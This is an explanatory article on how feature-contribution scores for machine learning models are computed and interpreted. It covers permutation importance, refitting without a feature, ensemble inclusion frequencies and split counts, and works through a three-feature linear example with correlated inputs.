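# Feature-contribution explanations for machine learning models: permutation importance, ensemble inclusion frequency and Shapley values

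## What a feature-contribution score measures, and the example used throughout

A feature-contribution score measures how much one input matters to a machine-learning model. For example, a bank's model might take an applicant's income, age and number of open accounts and return a probability of default. Each of the three inputs would get its own score. People want these scores for different reasons. An applicant whom the bank has turned down wants to know why, while a biologist who has trained a model on gene measurements may be much more interested in the genes than in the model.

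The scores go by several names (feature importance, variable importance, feature attribution), and the names cover many formulas. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) show the trouble this causes in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. They fit a random forest, a kind of model explained below, to 731 days of bicycle-rental records with 12 features, such as temperature and humidity. The model predicts well, accounting for 90% of the variance in rentals on test data. Two standard importance scores both place temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the records began in the top six, but in different orders, because the scores measure different things.

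### Models, loss and ensembles

A feature is one input variable, a column in a table whose rows might be people, days or loans. Statisticians also call it a predictor or covariate. The outcome, written Y, is the column to predict. Fitting, or training, a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions come close to the known outcomes in a set of training rows. The fitted model is a fixed function f that takes a value for every feature and returns a prediction.

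A loss measures how wrong a prediction is. With squared error, a prediction of 7 against a true value of 10 has a loss of 9. The average loss over many rows measures a model's performance, and lower is better. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training rows as well as real ones, which makes its average loss lower on those rows than on new ones. Analysts therefore keep some rows out of training and measure the loss on this held-out data. Importance scores have the same problem, because a feature that only helped the model fit chance patterns can look useful on the training rows but worthless on new ones.

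Many of the models that people want to explain are ensembles, which combine the predictions of many smaller models, usually decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no splits on features (age above 60 or not, income above 30,000 or not) that ends in a prediction. Single trees are unstable, meaning that changing a few training rows may produce quite a different tree. Bagging deals with this by training each tree on its own random sample of the rows, repeats allowed, and averaging the predictions. Each sample contains about 63% of the distinct rows, and the other 37% or so can serve as held-out data for that tree. A random forest is a bagged ensemble that considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split, so that one strong feature cannot be the first split in every tree. Boosting instead builds trees in sequence, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones,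 and adds up the predictions.

People want a summary with one number per feature largely because several hundred trees are hard to read, even though one tree with a few splits is easy.

### What the question is about

A local score describes one prediction, such as a patient's high predicted risk, while a global score describes the model over a whole dataset. Local scores commonly divide up the prediction. For example, if a patient's predicted risk is 12 points above the average, 7 of those points might come from blood pressure. Global scores more often concern the loss, which requires the true outcomes. An analyst can also average the sizes of many local scores and call the result global, but Ewald and colleagues point out that this average does not use the true outcomes. It measures how far a feature moves the predictions, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

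A second distinction, which causes more confusion, is between the features a model uses and the features that carry information about the outcome. The first depend on f, and the second on the data and the world behind them. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used data on 25,535 people from a US health survey to fit a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, so it has no effect on the model's predictions. But it is correlated with features the model does use, especially waist circumference, and so carries some of the same information. Conversely, an overfitted model may make heavy use of a feature that has no bearing on the outcome.

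Chen and colleagues say the choice between the two questions depends on the purpose. Someone refused by a bank needs an account of the bank's actual model, including its quirks, while a cancer researcher looking for genes that govern the response to a drug wants to learn about the genes and uses any one model only as a means to do so. In *xplainfi*, a software package for computing importance scores, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish a feature's importance to a single fitted model from its importance to a learning algorithm. Importance to an algorithm falls between the two questions, and an analyst can estimate it by retraining on different samples of the data and averaging. Their last target is the true relation between features and outcome, for which the best available model has to stand in.

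The question about the data is itself two questions. Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers. She may ask which of them are associated with the disease when each is taken by itself, or which she has to measure given that she already has all the others. The answers can differ. A noisy copy of a biomarker that is associated with the disease is also associated with it, but adds nothing once the original has been measured. Conversely, if the outcome is whether two fair coin tosses differ, neither toss alone helps predict it, but the two together determine it.

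### Running a model with an input missing

Most ways of scoring a feature compare what the model does with the feature and without it. But a function such as f = 2·x1 + x3 can't be computed without a value for x1, and most fitted models likewise need every input on every run. Some tree software accepts blanks, but only because its programmers added a rule for them. Anyone who removes a feature therefore has to decide what to put in its place. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) reviews 26 explanation methods that remove features and describes fourteen different ways of doing it. Some methods substitute a zero, which may be sensible for a pixel but is odd for a person's age. Others blur part of an image, or train a separate model for each subset of the features.

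For tabular data, the two most important conventions both replace the absent feature with many values and average the predictions. For example, a model might predict yearly medical costs from age and retirement status. For a retired woman of 72, an analyst wants the model's prediction when her retirement status is treated as known and her age as absent.

*Marginal sampling* fills in an absent feature from its overall distribution, regardless of the known features' values. The analyst draws ages from the whole dataset, runs the model on each with "retired" left in place, and averages the outputs. Some of those runs will combine "retired" with an age of 23.

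*Conditional sampling* draws an absent feature's value from its distribution given the known features. The analyst now draws ages only from retired people, most of them in their sixties or older, and averages as before.

In symbols, let K stand for the known features and A for the absent ones, with small letters for the values in the row at hand, capitals for random draws and E for the average. Then

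- marginal sampling gives E[f(xK, XA)];
- conditional sampling gives E[f(xK, XA) | XK = xK].

Chen and colleagues, like many others, call the marginal version interventional because it treats the known features as if somebody had set them by hand, which would break their dependence on the other features. They call the conditional version observational.

Marginal sampling can produce rows that could not exist; *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the example of a child under 16 with a driving licence. On such rows the model is extrapolating, meaning that it predicts for combinations of features unlike any in its training data, where nobody has checked its behaviour. Conditional sampling keeps to realistic rows, but the analyst must first estimate how the features vary together, which Covert and colleagues describe as computationally challenging. It also lets a known feature provide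 information about an absent one, and people disagree about whether that is a fault. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026) of methods for scoring single predictions, reports that the two conventions agree only when the features are independent. Which convention a contribution score should use is a long-standing dispute.

The word "marginal" has two unrelated meanings here. In "marginal sampling" it refers to a feature's marginal distribution, which is its distribution with all other features ignored, like the totals in the margin of a table. In "marginal contribution", a phrase from economics and game theory, it means additional, so a feature's marginal contribution is what it adds when it joins a group of others. Both meanings apply to one of the scores in the package of Burk and colleagues, which averages marginal contributions and can be computed by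 either marginal or conditional sampling. Statisticians also speak of a "marginal association" between a feature and the outcome, which is what the doctor asks about when considering each biomarker by itself.

### The worked example

Three features, X1, X2 and X3, have mean 0 and variance 1 and are jointly normal (every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve). X1 and X2 correlate at 0.9, as readings from two thermometers a few streets apart might. X3 is independent of both. The outcome is

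Y = 2·X1 + X3

exactly, with no noise, and the fitted model has the same form:

f = 2·x1 + x3.

X2 does not occur in f, but it still helps predict Y. The variance of Y is 4 + 1 = 5. Because X1 is on average 0.9 times X2, the best prediction of Y from X2 alone is 1.8·X2, which accounts for 1.8² = 3.24 of that variance. X3, which the model uses, accounts for only 1.

| Feature | Weight in f | Correlation with Y | Share of Y's variance that the feature accounts for alone |
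|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 0.89 | 80% |
| X2 | 0 | 0.80 | 65% |
| X3 | 1 | 0.45 | 20% |

The shares add up to 165% because X1 and X2 largely carry the same information.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that we can't say whether a feature such as X2 is relevant until we define irrelevance, and they give several definitions. X2 is irrelevant under some of them. It is irrelevant to the function, because changing x2 never changes f. It is also irrelevant once the other features are known, because X1 and X3 already determine Y. Taken by itself, however, X2 is relevant, with a correlation of 0.80. X2 is causally relevant if intervening to change it would change Y, which depends on facts that the set-up leaves out. Suppose that the equation for Y describes a real mechanism. If X2 affects X1, raising X2 also raises Y. If instead X1 affects X2, or a common cause affects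 both, raising X2 doesn't change Y.

The two kinds of sampling also give different results here. Suppose X2 is the only known feature and its value is 1. Under marginal sampling, X1 and X3 both average 0, so the average prediction is 0, as it would be for any other value of X2. Under conditional sampling, X1 averages 0.9 and X3 averages 0, so the average prediction is 1.8. If X3 is the only known feature, both kinds of sampling give an average prediction of x3, because X3 is independent of the other features.

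The example is simpler than real data in at least two respects. First, a linear formula behaves the same way everywhere, so it extrapolates safely. Marginal sampling can pair X1 = 2 with X2 = −2, a gap of about nine standard deviations for features that correlate at 0.9, and f still returns a sensible number, whereas a forest trained on real rows might not. Second, a fitted model seldom matches the truth so closely. Burk and colleagues demonstrate their package with almost the same set-up, but with a correlation of 0.8, some noise and a fourth feature unrelated to the other features or the target. The random forest they fit does use X2 slightly, probably because the random subset of features considered at some splits leaves out X1, and X2 is then the best substitute. The exact model is less realistic, but it is worth using because many of the scores can be worked out by hand.

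Which feature matters most depends on the criterion. X1 has the largest weight in f and the highest correlation with Y. But if X1 were removed and the model retrained, X2 could replace most of its contribution, whereas no other feature could replace X3's. Second place also depends on the criterion, since X3 has a weight in f while X2 is more strongly correlated with Y.

Some people judge a feature's importance by how much the average loss rises when they shuffle its values or retrain the model without it. Others judge it in proportion to how often the members of an ensemble include the feature. A third group uses Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff. A feature's Shapley value is the value it adds when it joins the features already present, averaged over every order in which the features could join. Sceptics doubt that one number per feature can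 do what people want it to do. They can cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues which, as Sarpong and Commey summarise it, shows that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements all at once.

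## Importance as lost performance: permutation and leave-one-out refitting

Many people judge a feature of a machine-learning model by how much worse the model's predictions get without it. Similarly, if a weather service switches off one of its thermometers and its forecasts stay as accurate as before, the forecasts evidently did not need that thermometer.

Measuring importance as lost performance requires only predictions and true outcomes, so it works for a neural network as well as for a linear formula. The score is in the units of the loss. If a hospital measures its model's error in days of stay, a feature's score is also a number of days, and a bank that knows what a wrong decision costs can convert a score into money. A model's weights have neither advantage, because most models have no single weight per feature, and in those that do, switching income from pounds to pence divides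 its weight by 100 although the predictions stay the same.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, add that a loss-based score measures how heavily a model relies on a feature, which the usual substitutes don't. A significance test can detect a relationship between a feature and the outcome without measuring its strength, and knowing that a fitting method selected a feature doesn't show how much the model depends on it. They suggest using a loss-based score to find the features that people must record precisely, or the circumstances in which a model is likely to fail.

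### Breiman's procedure

Most later versions are based on the one Breiman (2001) proposed in *Random Forests*. It uses the rows left out of each tree's random sample, which he calls out-of-bag rows. For a forest that predicts a class, such as diseased or healthy, it works as follows.

1. Grow a tree on its random sample and collect its out-of-bag rows.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among those rows, leaving all the other columns alone.
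3. Run the altered rows down the tree and save the class it predicts for each.
4. Restore the column and do the same for every other feature, then move on to the next tree.
5. When the forest is complete, take each row and count the saved votes from the trees that did not train on it. The most common class is the forest's prediction with that feature shuffled.
6. Compare these predictions with the true classes, and report the percentage by which the error rate exceeds the out-of-bag error rate with every feature intact.

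The analyst fits the forest only once and needs no separate test set. Shuffling also preserves the column's distribution. Every age is still there, but most now belong to the wrong person, so the column is no longer related to the outcome. This is marginal sampling with one absent feature, except that the analyst averages the losses instead of the predictions.

In one of Breiman's examples, a random forest predicts the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate. When he ran the forest again with that vote as its only feature, the test error was 4.3%, about the same as with all 16.

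His other example uses 768 rows of diabetes data with eight features. Feature 2 had by far the highest score, followed by features 8 and 6. A forest using feature 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, against 23.1% with all eight. Adding feature 8 lowered the error only to 29.4%, whereas adding feature 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. So the feature with the second-highest score was almost useless to a forest that already had feature 2.

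Breiman explains this by imagining two identical, informative features. The trees pick each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount, but a forest that has one gains nothing from the other. He thought feature 8 carried some of the same information as feature 2, and he called his method "only a beginning".

### The general version and its choices

Nothing in the idea depends on trees. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of a widely used Python library, gives a version for any fitted model. The analyst computes the model's average loss on a dataset, shuffles one column, computes the loss again, repeats this K times with new shuffles, and averages. If L0 is the original loss and L1 to LK are the losses after each shuffle, then

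permutation importance = (L1 + … + LK)/K − L0.

For a metric on which higher is better, such as accuracy, the subtraction goes the other way round. Fisher and colleagues prefer a ratio, which they call model reliance:

model reliance = (expected loss with the feature shuffled) / (expected loss with the data intact).

A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that scrambling has no effect. Ratios below 1 are odd but can occur when a model has learned a positive correlation between the feature and the outcome and the true correlation is negative, so that scrambled values do less harm than the real ones. The ratio has no units, which makes it easier to compare models that predict different outcomes, but it doesn't express the increase in loss in days or pounds, as the difference does.

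The score from a single shuffle depends partly on chance. Fisher and colleagues remove this randomness by combining every row with the feature value of every other row, which for 1,000 rows means 999,000 predictions per feature. If that is too many, they split the rows into halves and swap the feature's values between them. Most software repeats the shuffle instead. scikit-learn's own example uses 30 repeats on a different diabetes dataset from Breiman's, and its top feature scores 0.204 with a standard deviation of 0.050 across the shuffles. More repeats make the average steadier, but they don't reduce the error from having few rows.

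Permutation importance also depends on the metric. In the scikit-learn example, three metrics give much the same ranking, but this is not guaranteed, and the page warns particularly about data in which one class is rare. Suppose 3% of a bank's borrowers default and its model gives probabilities of default between 1% and 30%. If the bank predicts default only when the probability is above 50%, it never predicts one. Accuracy stays at 97% whichever column the analyst shuffles, so every feature scores zero. A metric that uses the probabilities themselves would show that some features help to tell risky borrowers from safe ones.

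scikit-learn suggests held-out rows for finding out which features help the model on new data, and treats a feature that matters only on the training rows as a possible cause of overfitting. Fisher and colleagues are less strict. They prove a bound on the error of estimated model reliance that holds for all the models in a class at once, so with enough rows and a simple enough class an analyst can train and score on the same data.

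Even on held-out rows, an informative feature can get a low score if the model is weak. Suppose that Y is exactly the square of X, and that X is symmetric around zero. The best-fitting straight line is flat, so a linear model puts no weight on X and shuffling X has no effect, although X determines Y completely. The score correctly describes how much the model relies on X, but not how well X can predict Y. An analyst should therefore check that the model predicts well before using the score to judge the feature.

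Finally, the analyst can shuffle several columns together as a block, which preserves the relations among them. This is the natural choice when several yes-or-no columns encode one thing, such as a person's region. It also measures the group's joint importance. Hooker and Mentch (2019) note in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* that the joint importance of two correlated features can't be recovered from their individual scores.

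### The result for linear models

For a linear model with squared-error loss, the permutation score has a simple formula. Let b be the feature's weight, x its value in some row and x′ the value that the shuffle puts there. Let e be the model's error on the row before shuffling, Y − f. Replacing x by x′ changes the prediction by b(x′ − x), so the new error is e + b(x − x′). Its square is

e² + 2b·e·(x − x′) + b²(x − x′)².

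Now average each term over rows and shuffles.

- The first term gives the original loss.
- The second averages to zero. Least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear model, leaves errors that average zero and have no correlation with any feature, and x′ has no connection with e.
- In the third, x and x′ behave like two independent draws from the same distribution, so their average squared difference is twice the variance.

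Subtracting the original loss leaves

expected permutation importance = 2·b²·Var(X).

Hooker and Mentch prove this for the training rows. In the worked example, where f = 2·x1 + x3 and every variance is 1, the scores are 2·4 = 8 for X1, 0 for X2 and 2·1 = 2 for X3.

The 0.9 correlation between X1 and X2 doesn't affect these numbers, because the formula contains only the feature's own weight and variance. Flexible models don't follow the formula as closely, because shuffling correlated features makes them extrapolate, but it can still be a fair guide. Burk and colleagues computed permutation importance for a random forest on their noisy version of the example, which has a correlation of 0.8. The scores were 6.67, 0.15 and 1.82 for the three features, and almost exactly zero for the fourth, unrelated one.

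The factor of 2 arises because shuffling a feature both hides its true values and gives the model wrong ones. X1 accounts for only 4 of the 5 units of variance in Y, but shuffling it raises the loss by 8. Holding X1 at its average in every row would raise the loss by 4, and the variation in the wrong values adds another 4. Burk and colleagues also fitted boosted trees and measured R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model accounts for, which can't exceed 1. Shuffling X1 lowered R² by 1.62, so the model did worse than predicting the average outcome every time.

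The ratio version is undefined in the example because the original loss is zero. If Y also contained noise with a variance of 1, the differences would still be 8, 0 and 2, and the model reliances would be 9, 1 and 3. With a noise variance of 0.04, model reliance on X1 would be 201. In *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, Altmann got enormous ratios in simulations where linear models fitted almost perfectly. The ratio depends on how predictable the outcome is as well as on how the model uses the feature.

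### Refitting without the feature

An analyst can also train the model again without the feature, instead of giving it wrong values. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues proposed one such procedure, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). The analyst splits the rows in two and fits a model on one part, then deletes the feature's column and runs the same fitting procedure on the same rows. On each row of the other part, the reduced model's absolute error minus the full model's measures how much performance is lost without the feature. The score is the mean or median of these differences. Lei and colleagues suggest that the median may be more stable. Other losses, such as squared error, can also be used.

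Refitting can help distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones that a method also selected, as one simulation by Lei and colleagues shows. They generated 200 rows with 500 features, only five of which affected the outcome. They fitted the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero, on half of the rows. It kept all five relevant features and twelve irrelevant ones. They then refitted it without each of these 17 features in turn. On the other half of the rows, the median rise in error was well above zero for the five relevant features and close to zero for the other twelve.

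The main drawback of refitting is the extra computation. Permutation requires one fit and many predictions, while refitting requires one more fit per feature, so 500 features require 501 fits. If the fitting procedure is partly random, as a forest's is, the analyst should also repeat each fit. Altmann points out that refitting results can't be steadied by shuffling again, as permutation results can, because the column has been deleted. He considers a single split into training and test rows unsuitable for LOCO and uses ten random splits instead.

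Fisher and colleagues object that a score computed from two models can't measure how much either model relies on the feature. They call the score algorithm reliance, because the two models share a fitting procedure. The objection matters to people like the bank's rejected applicant, who want to know about one model.

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, go in the other direction and drop the fitting procedure from the definition too. They start from a measure of how well a function predicts, such as R², accuracy, or the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. They then compare two ideal functions:

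importance = (performance of the best possible function of all the features) − (performance of the best possible function that ignores this feature).

The definition also covers groups of features. The score can never be negative, because a function of all the features can ignore some of them. With real fitted models it can be negative, since deleting a useless column sometimes improves the predictions. Nobody has the ideal functions, so an analyst estimates the score by training flexible models with and without the feature, much as in LOCO. But the target is now a property of the population from which the rows came. Williamson and colleagues chose this target because a feature that is very valuable for prediction can look unimportant when one algorithm makes little use of it.

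In the worked example, the best model without X1 is 1.8·X2 + X3. Its error is 2·X1 − 1.8·X2, which is twice the part of X1 that X2 can't predict. That part has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the loss rises from 0 to 4·0.19 = 0.76. Deleting X2 leaves the loss at 0. Without X3, the best model is 2·X1, whose error is X3, so the loss rises to 1. Williamson's measure, with R² as the metric, divides these increases by the variance of Y and gives 0.152, 0 and 0.2.

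| Feature or group | Rise in loss after shuffling | Rise in loss after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 8 | 0.76 |
| X2 | 0 | 0 |
| X3 | 2 | 1 |
| X1 and X2 together | 8 | 4 |
| All three together | 10 | 5 |

### Why X1 and X3 change places

Shuffling ranks X1 well above X3, while refitting ranks X3 above X1. Both calculations are correct, because shuffling measures how much the fitted model relies on a feature and refitting measures how well the other features could replace it. Suppose that X1 and X2 are two thermometers, and that a program in daily use computes f from their readings. If the first thermometer starts sending scrambled readings and nobody notices, the average loss rises by 8. If the operators retrain the program without that thermometer, the second one provides most of the same information, and the loss rises by 0.76. No other feature can replace X3, so refitting ranks it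 above X1.

If X1 and X2 have correlation r, the refitting score of X1 is 4(1 − r²), so X1 ranks below X3, which scores 1, once r exceeds about 0.87. The permutation scores of X1 and X3 stay at 8 and 2 whatever the value of r. Hooker and Mentch show that, for linear models in general, refitting without a feature raises the loss by the feature's squared weight times the part of its variance that the other features can't predict.

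Permutation and refitting can diverge even faster with forests. Altmann simulated an outcome that depends equally on four features and raised the correlation between two of them from 0 to 0.99. As it rose, the forest's permutation scores ranked the correlated pair above the other two features. Refitting ranked the pair below them, and at 0.99 deleting either member of the pair barely changed the error. Hooker and Mentch report a similar case using hourly bicycle-rental records with 14 features. Temperature ranked high in the forest's out-of-bag permutation scores but low when they shuffled the column first and then trained a new forest, probably because the new forest could use the "feels-like" temperature in the data instead.

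If X2 were an exact copy of X1, both would have a refitting score of 0. An analyst who relied on those scores to shorten the feature list and deleted both would lose 4 units of accuracy.

Shuffling can also make copied features look less important if the model divides its weight between them. If X1 and X2 are exact copies, the models 2·x1 + x3 and x1 + x2 + x3 give identical predictions, but X1 scores 8 and X2 scores 0 in the first, while each scores 2 in the second. scikit-learn's documentation includes a forest trained on breast-cancer data with many strongly correlated features, in which every feature looks unimportant. The documentation suggests clustering similar features and keeping one from each cluster.

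### Interactions and totals

In the earlier example of the two fair coins, now called X1 and X2, the outcome is whether they differ (the exclusive-or function). A model that computes this function exactly has an error rate of 0, and guessing without any features has an error rate of 0.5, so the model's total gain is 0.5.

Shuffling either coin alone makes the model wrong half the time, so X1 and X2 each score 0.5. Refitting gives the same scores, because a model with only one of the coins can do no better than guess. The two scores add up to 1, twice the total gain. If the outcome is instead whether three coins show an odd number of heads, each coin scores 0.5 and the sum is three times the total gain.

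This happens because each score includes the whole of any interaction in which the feature takes part. If a safe needs two keys, losing either one locks the owner out of everything inside, so adding the two losses would count the contents twice. Overlapping features have the opposite effect on refitting scores. In the worked example, the refitting scores add up to only 1.76, although the model removes all 5 units of variance, because neither score includes what X1 and X2 share. With squared error, the wrong values introduced by shuffling also raise the sum, and the permutation scores in the example add up to 10. In scikit-learn's diabetes example, the top four features have scores of 0.204, 0.176, 0.088 and 0.056, which add up to 0.524, but the R² of the whole model is only 0.356.

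None of this matters for a decision about a single feature, since losing one coin does lower performance by 0.5. But the scores are not shares of the model's performance, and adding them up doesn't give the performance lost when several features are removed together. In the worked example, the refitting scores for X1 and X2 add up to 0.76, but removing both lowers performance by 4.

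## Importance as frequency of use: how often an ensemble includes a feature

A model-fitting procedure might pick different features if the training rows were slightly different. Some analysts therefore fit many models and count how many use each feature. Suppose a biologist has 115 samples and several thousand genes. A gene that appears in one model may have been selected because of a few unusual samples. If it appears in 95 of 100 models, each fitted to a different random part of the data, its selection doesn't depend on any one sample.

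Counting also takes little computation. Once the models exist, the analyst only has to look up which features they use, whereas permutation importance requires new predictions for every feature. Because counting doesn't remove any features, the analyst also doesn't have to decide what to put in place of a missing one.

In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) demonstrate the advantage on 115 samples from a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, with measurements of 4,088 genes. They shuffled all but six of the genes across the samples, so that only those six could have a real relationship with vitamin production. When they fitted the lasso and tuned it for accurate prediction in the usual way, the model included 14 shuffled genes. When they instead ran the lasso on many random halves of the samples and ranked the genes by how often it selected them, the top four were all unshuffled.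 With some extra randomness in the selection step, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled one.

### Counting models

The simplest version uses bootstrap samples, the random samples with repeats on which bagging trains its trees. The analyst draws B of them and runs the same selection procedure on each. The procedure can be the lasso, or a regression that drops every feature that fails a significance test. Then

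bootstrap inclusion frequency = (number of the B models that include the feature) / B.

The frequency depends on how strict the procedure is. Suppose the procedure uses the usual 5% test, keeping a feature if its estimated weight is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In a large dataset, a feature whose weight is two standard errors from zero passes in about 52% of bootstrap samples, and one at four standard errors passes in about 98%. Features at six and sixty standard errors both pass in almost every sample, so the frequency doesn't distinguish between them.

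Bayesian model averaging assigns probabilities to models instead of resampling the rows. Each subset of the features defines a candidate model. The analyst gives each model a prior probability, and Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the models that fit the data well and lowers the others. The results are posterior probabilities, and

posterior inclusion probability = sum of the posterior probabilities of all models that include the feature.

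With two features, A and B, the posterior probabilities might be 0.5 for the model with A alone, 0.3 for the model with both, 0.15 for B alone and 0.05 for neither. The inclusion probability is then 0.8 for A and 0.45 for B. A common rule is to keep the features whose inclusion probability is at least one half. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention this rule as a forerunner of their own method.

An economist who wants to explain why some countries grow faster than others might have 60 candidate features, such as schooling and the price of investment goods, and fewer than 100 countries. The 60 features can be combined into more than a billion billion models. Software can't fit them all, so it draws a sample in which more probable models appear more often. A feature's inclusion probability is roughly the share of sampled models that contain it. This probability also depends on the prior. If the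 economist expects about six of the 60 features to matter, each starts with an inclusion probability of 10%, and a feature still at 10% after the analysis has gained no support from the data.

### Stability selection and its bound

Stability selection, the method of Meinshausen and Bühlmann, gives a rule for how high a frequency has to be. The analyst draws a random half of the rows without repeats, runs the selection procedure on it, and records which features it selects. After many such draws, typically about 100, the analyst keeps every feature whose selection frequency is at least π, a threshold above one half. If p is the number of features and q is the average number that the procedure selects from one half of the rows, then under two assumptions

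expected number of false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)·p).

With p = 1,000, q = 20 and π = 0.9, the bound is 400/(0.8·1,000) = 0.5, which means an average of at most one useless feature per two such analyses. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises the bound to 2. To return it to 0.5, the analyst would have to make the procedure stricter so that q falls to 10.

The bound holds if the procedure is equally likely to select each useless feature and does no worse than random guessing. Shah and Samworth (2011) prove it in *Variable selection with error control* for a variant that splits the rows into two halves and uses both. With the numbers above, their argument works like this.

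1. Under the two assumptions, the chance that the procedure selects a given useless feature from one half is at most q/p = 0.02.
2. The two halves have no rows in common, so the chance that it selects the feature from both is at most 0.02² = 0.0004.
3. If a feature's overall frequency is 0.9, the procedure misses it in at most a tenth of the halves. It must then have selected the feature from both halves in at least 80% of the splits.
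4. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity that averages 0.0004 has a probability of at most 0.0004/0.8 = 0.0005 of reaching 0.8.
5. There are at most 1,000 useless features, so the expected number that pass is at most 0.5.

A small q lowers the bound but can exclude relevant features. The frequencies of all the features add up to q, so with q = 20 at most 22 features can reach 0.9, even if 50 are relevant. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), which applies stability selection to boosting, therefore advises making q large enough for the procedure to select all the relevant features.

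Shah and Samworth consider the first assumption very strong. It fails whenever a useless feature is correlated with a useful one, as X2 is with X1 in the worked example, because the procedure will select the useless feature more often than an unrelated one. They also prove a bound that needs neither assumption, but it limits how many rarely selected features are kept, rather than how many irrelevant ones. Suppose the procedure selects 50 of 1,000 features from half the rows. With a threshold of 0.6, stability selection keeps, on average, at most a quarter as many features with below-average selection rates as a single run would. An irrelevant feature that the procedure selects consistently will still pass.

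### Counting splits in trees

A random forest or a boosted ensemble already contains many trees, so an analyst can count within a single fitted model:

split share = (number of splits on the feature) / (number of splits in the whole ensemble).

Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) combine this with the Bayesian approach. BART adds up the predictions of many small trees, as boosting does, but it revises every tree over and over instead of fixing each one when it is built. Each round of revisions gives a complete ensemble, which serves as one draw from the posterior distribution. Chipman, George and McCulloch (2010), in *BART*, compute a feature's split share in each of the K draws and average:

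BART inclusion proportion = (s1 + … + sK)/K, where sk is the feature's split share in draw k.

One application used 266 measurements of the structure of chemical compounds as features to predict which compounds were active against a virus or similar target. The same three features ranked highest whether the ensemble had 5, 10 or 20 trees. Equal use would give each feature about 0.4% of the splits, but the most used features had between 5% and 10%.

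An analyst can instead calculate the share of draws in which a feature occurs at least once. *Posterior Summarization for Variable Selection in Bayesian Tree Ensembles* (Ye and Li, 2025) reviews both measures. They can differ greatly. If every draw has 50 splits and exactly one is on age, age has an inclusion proportion of 2% but occurs in 100% of the draws.

### Counts in the worked example

In the worked example, Y = 2·X1 + X3, and X2 is correlated with X1 at 0.9. Suppose every tree in a forest has a single split. For each tree, two of the three features are picked at random, and the tree splits on the one that reduces the squared error more. With plenty of data, that is the feature with the higher correlation with Y. The correlations are 0.89 for X1, 0.80 for X2 and 0.45 for X3, so a tree splits on X1 whenever X1 is in the pair and on X2 otherwise. The three pairs are equally likely, so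 the split shares are 2/3 for X1, 1/3 for X2 and 0 for X3.

This ranks X2, which isn't in the formula for Y, above X3, which no other feature can replace. A tree with one split can use only one feature, so the software compares features by how well each predicts Y alone, and X2 does that better than X3.

The counts correctly describe this forest, which does use X2 and never uses X3. They don't describe the model f = 2·x1 + x3, and they change with a setting that has nothing to do with the data:

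| Features considered for each tree | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Boosting would reverse the order of X2 and X3. Suppose each new one-split tree can use any of the three features. The first trees split on X1. As they account for more of its effect, the remaining errors depend more and more on X3, so later trees begin to split on it. With enough data, X2 is never the best choice, because X1 predicts whatever remains of its own effect at least as well as X2 does.

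A split count doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. If the outcome were −2·X1 + X3, and X2 were still correlated with X1 at 0.9, the forest would have the same split shares, although raising X1 would now lower the outcome. The count also doesn't measure the size of a feature's effect. One split uses all the information in a yes-or-no feature, even if that feature changes the outcome by 10 units, while a continuous feature that gradually changes the outcome by 3 units may need a dozen splits. And because a count describes the whole ensemble, it can't explain a single prediction. If a bank's model splits on income in 40% of cases, that doesn't tell a rejected applicant whether income counted for or against the application.

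### Splits won by chance

Features with many possible values tend to get too many splits. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) generated 120 rows with five features. One was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. The outcome was a coin toss unrelated to any of the features, so all five should have been used equally often. Over 1,000 repetitions, the standard random-forest software used the features with more categories clearly more often.

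The software tries every possible split on a feature and keeps the best one. There is one way to divide two categories into two groups, but there are 7 ways to divide four and 524,287 ways to divide twenty. The more splits the software tries, the more likely one of them is to fit the training rows well by chance.

The bias can hide a real effect. In a second simulation, the probability of a positive outcome was 0.3 in one category of the two-category feature and 0.7 in the other. The other four features were still useless. The average split counts from the standard software did not show which feature was useful.

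Strobl and colleagues found that bootstrap sampling is another source of bias. In the original data, a feature unrelated to the outcome passes a 5% significance test 5% of the time. A bootstrap sample repeats some rows and omits others, which adds about as much chance variation as the original sampling did. This roughly doubles the variance of the test statistic, so the feature passes about 17% of the time. Strobl and colleagues observed this kind of shift in simulations and found it stronger for features with more categories. Sampling without repeats avoids the problem because it produces an ordinary, smaller sample.

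Their remedy has two parts. Each tree first chooses a feature by a significance test that allows for the number of categories, and only then chooses where to split it. Each tree also trains on 63.2% of the rows, drawn without repeats. With both changes, the useless features had equally low counts and the useful one had a clearly higher count. The new forest also had a lower error rate, 34% against 40% for the standard version. Permutation importance improved too. When the two probabilities were 0.4 and 0.6, the useful feature had the highest permutation score in 41% of runs with the standard forest and 73% with the new one.

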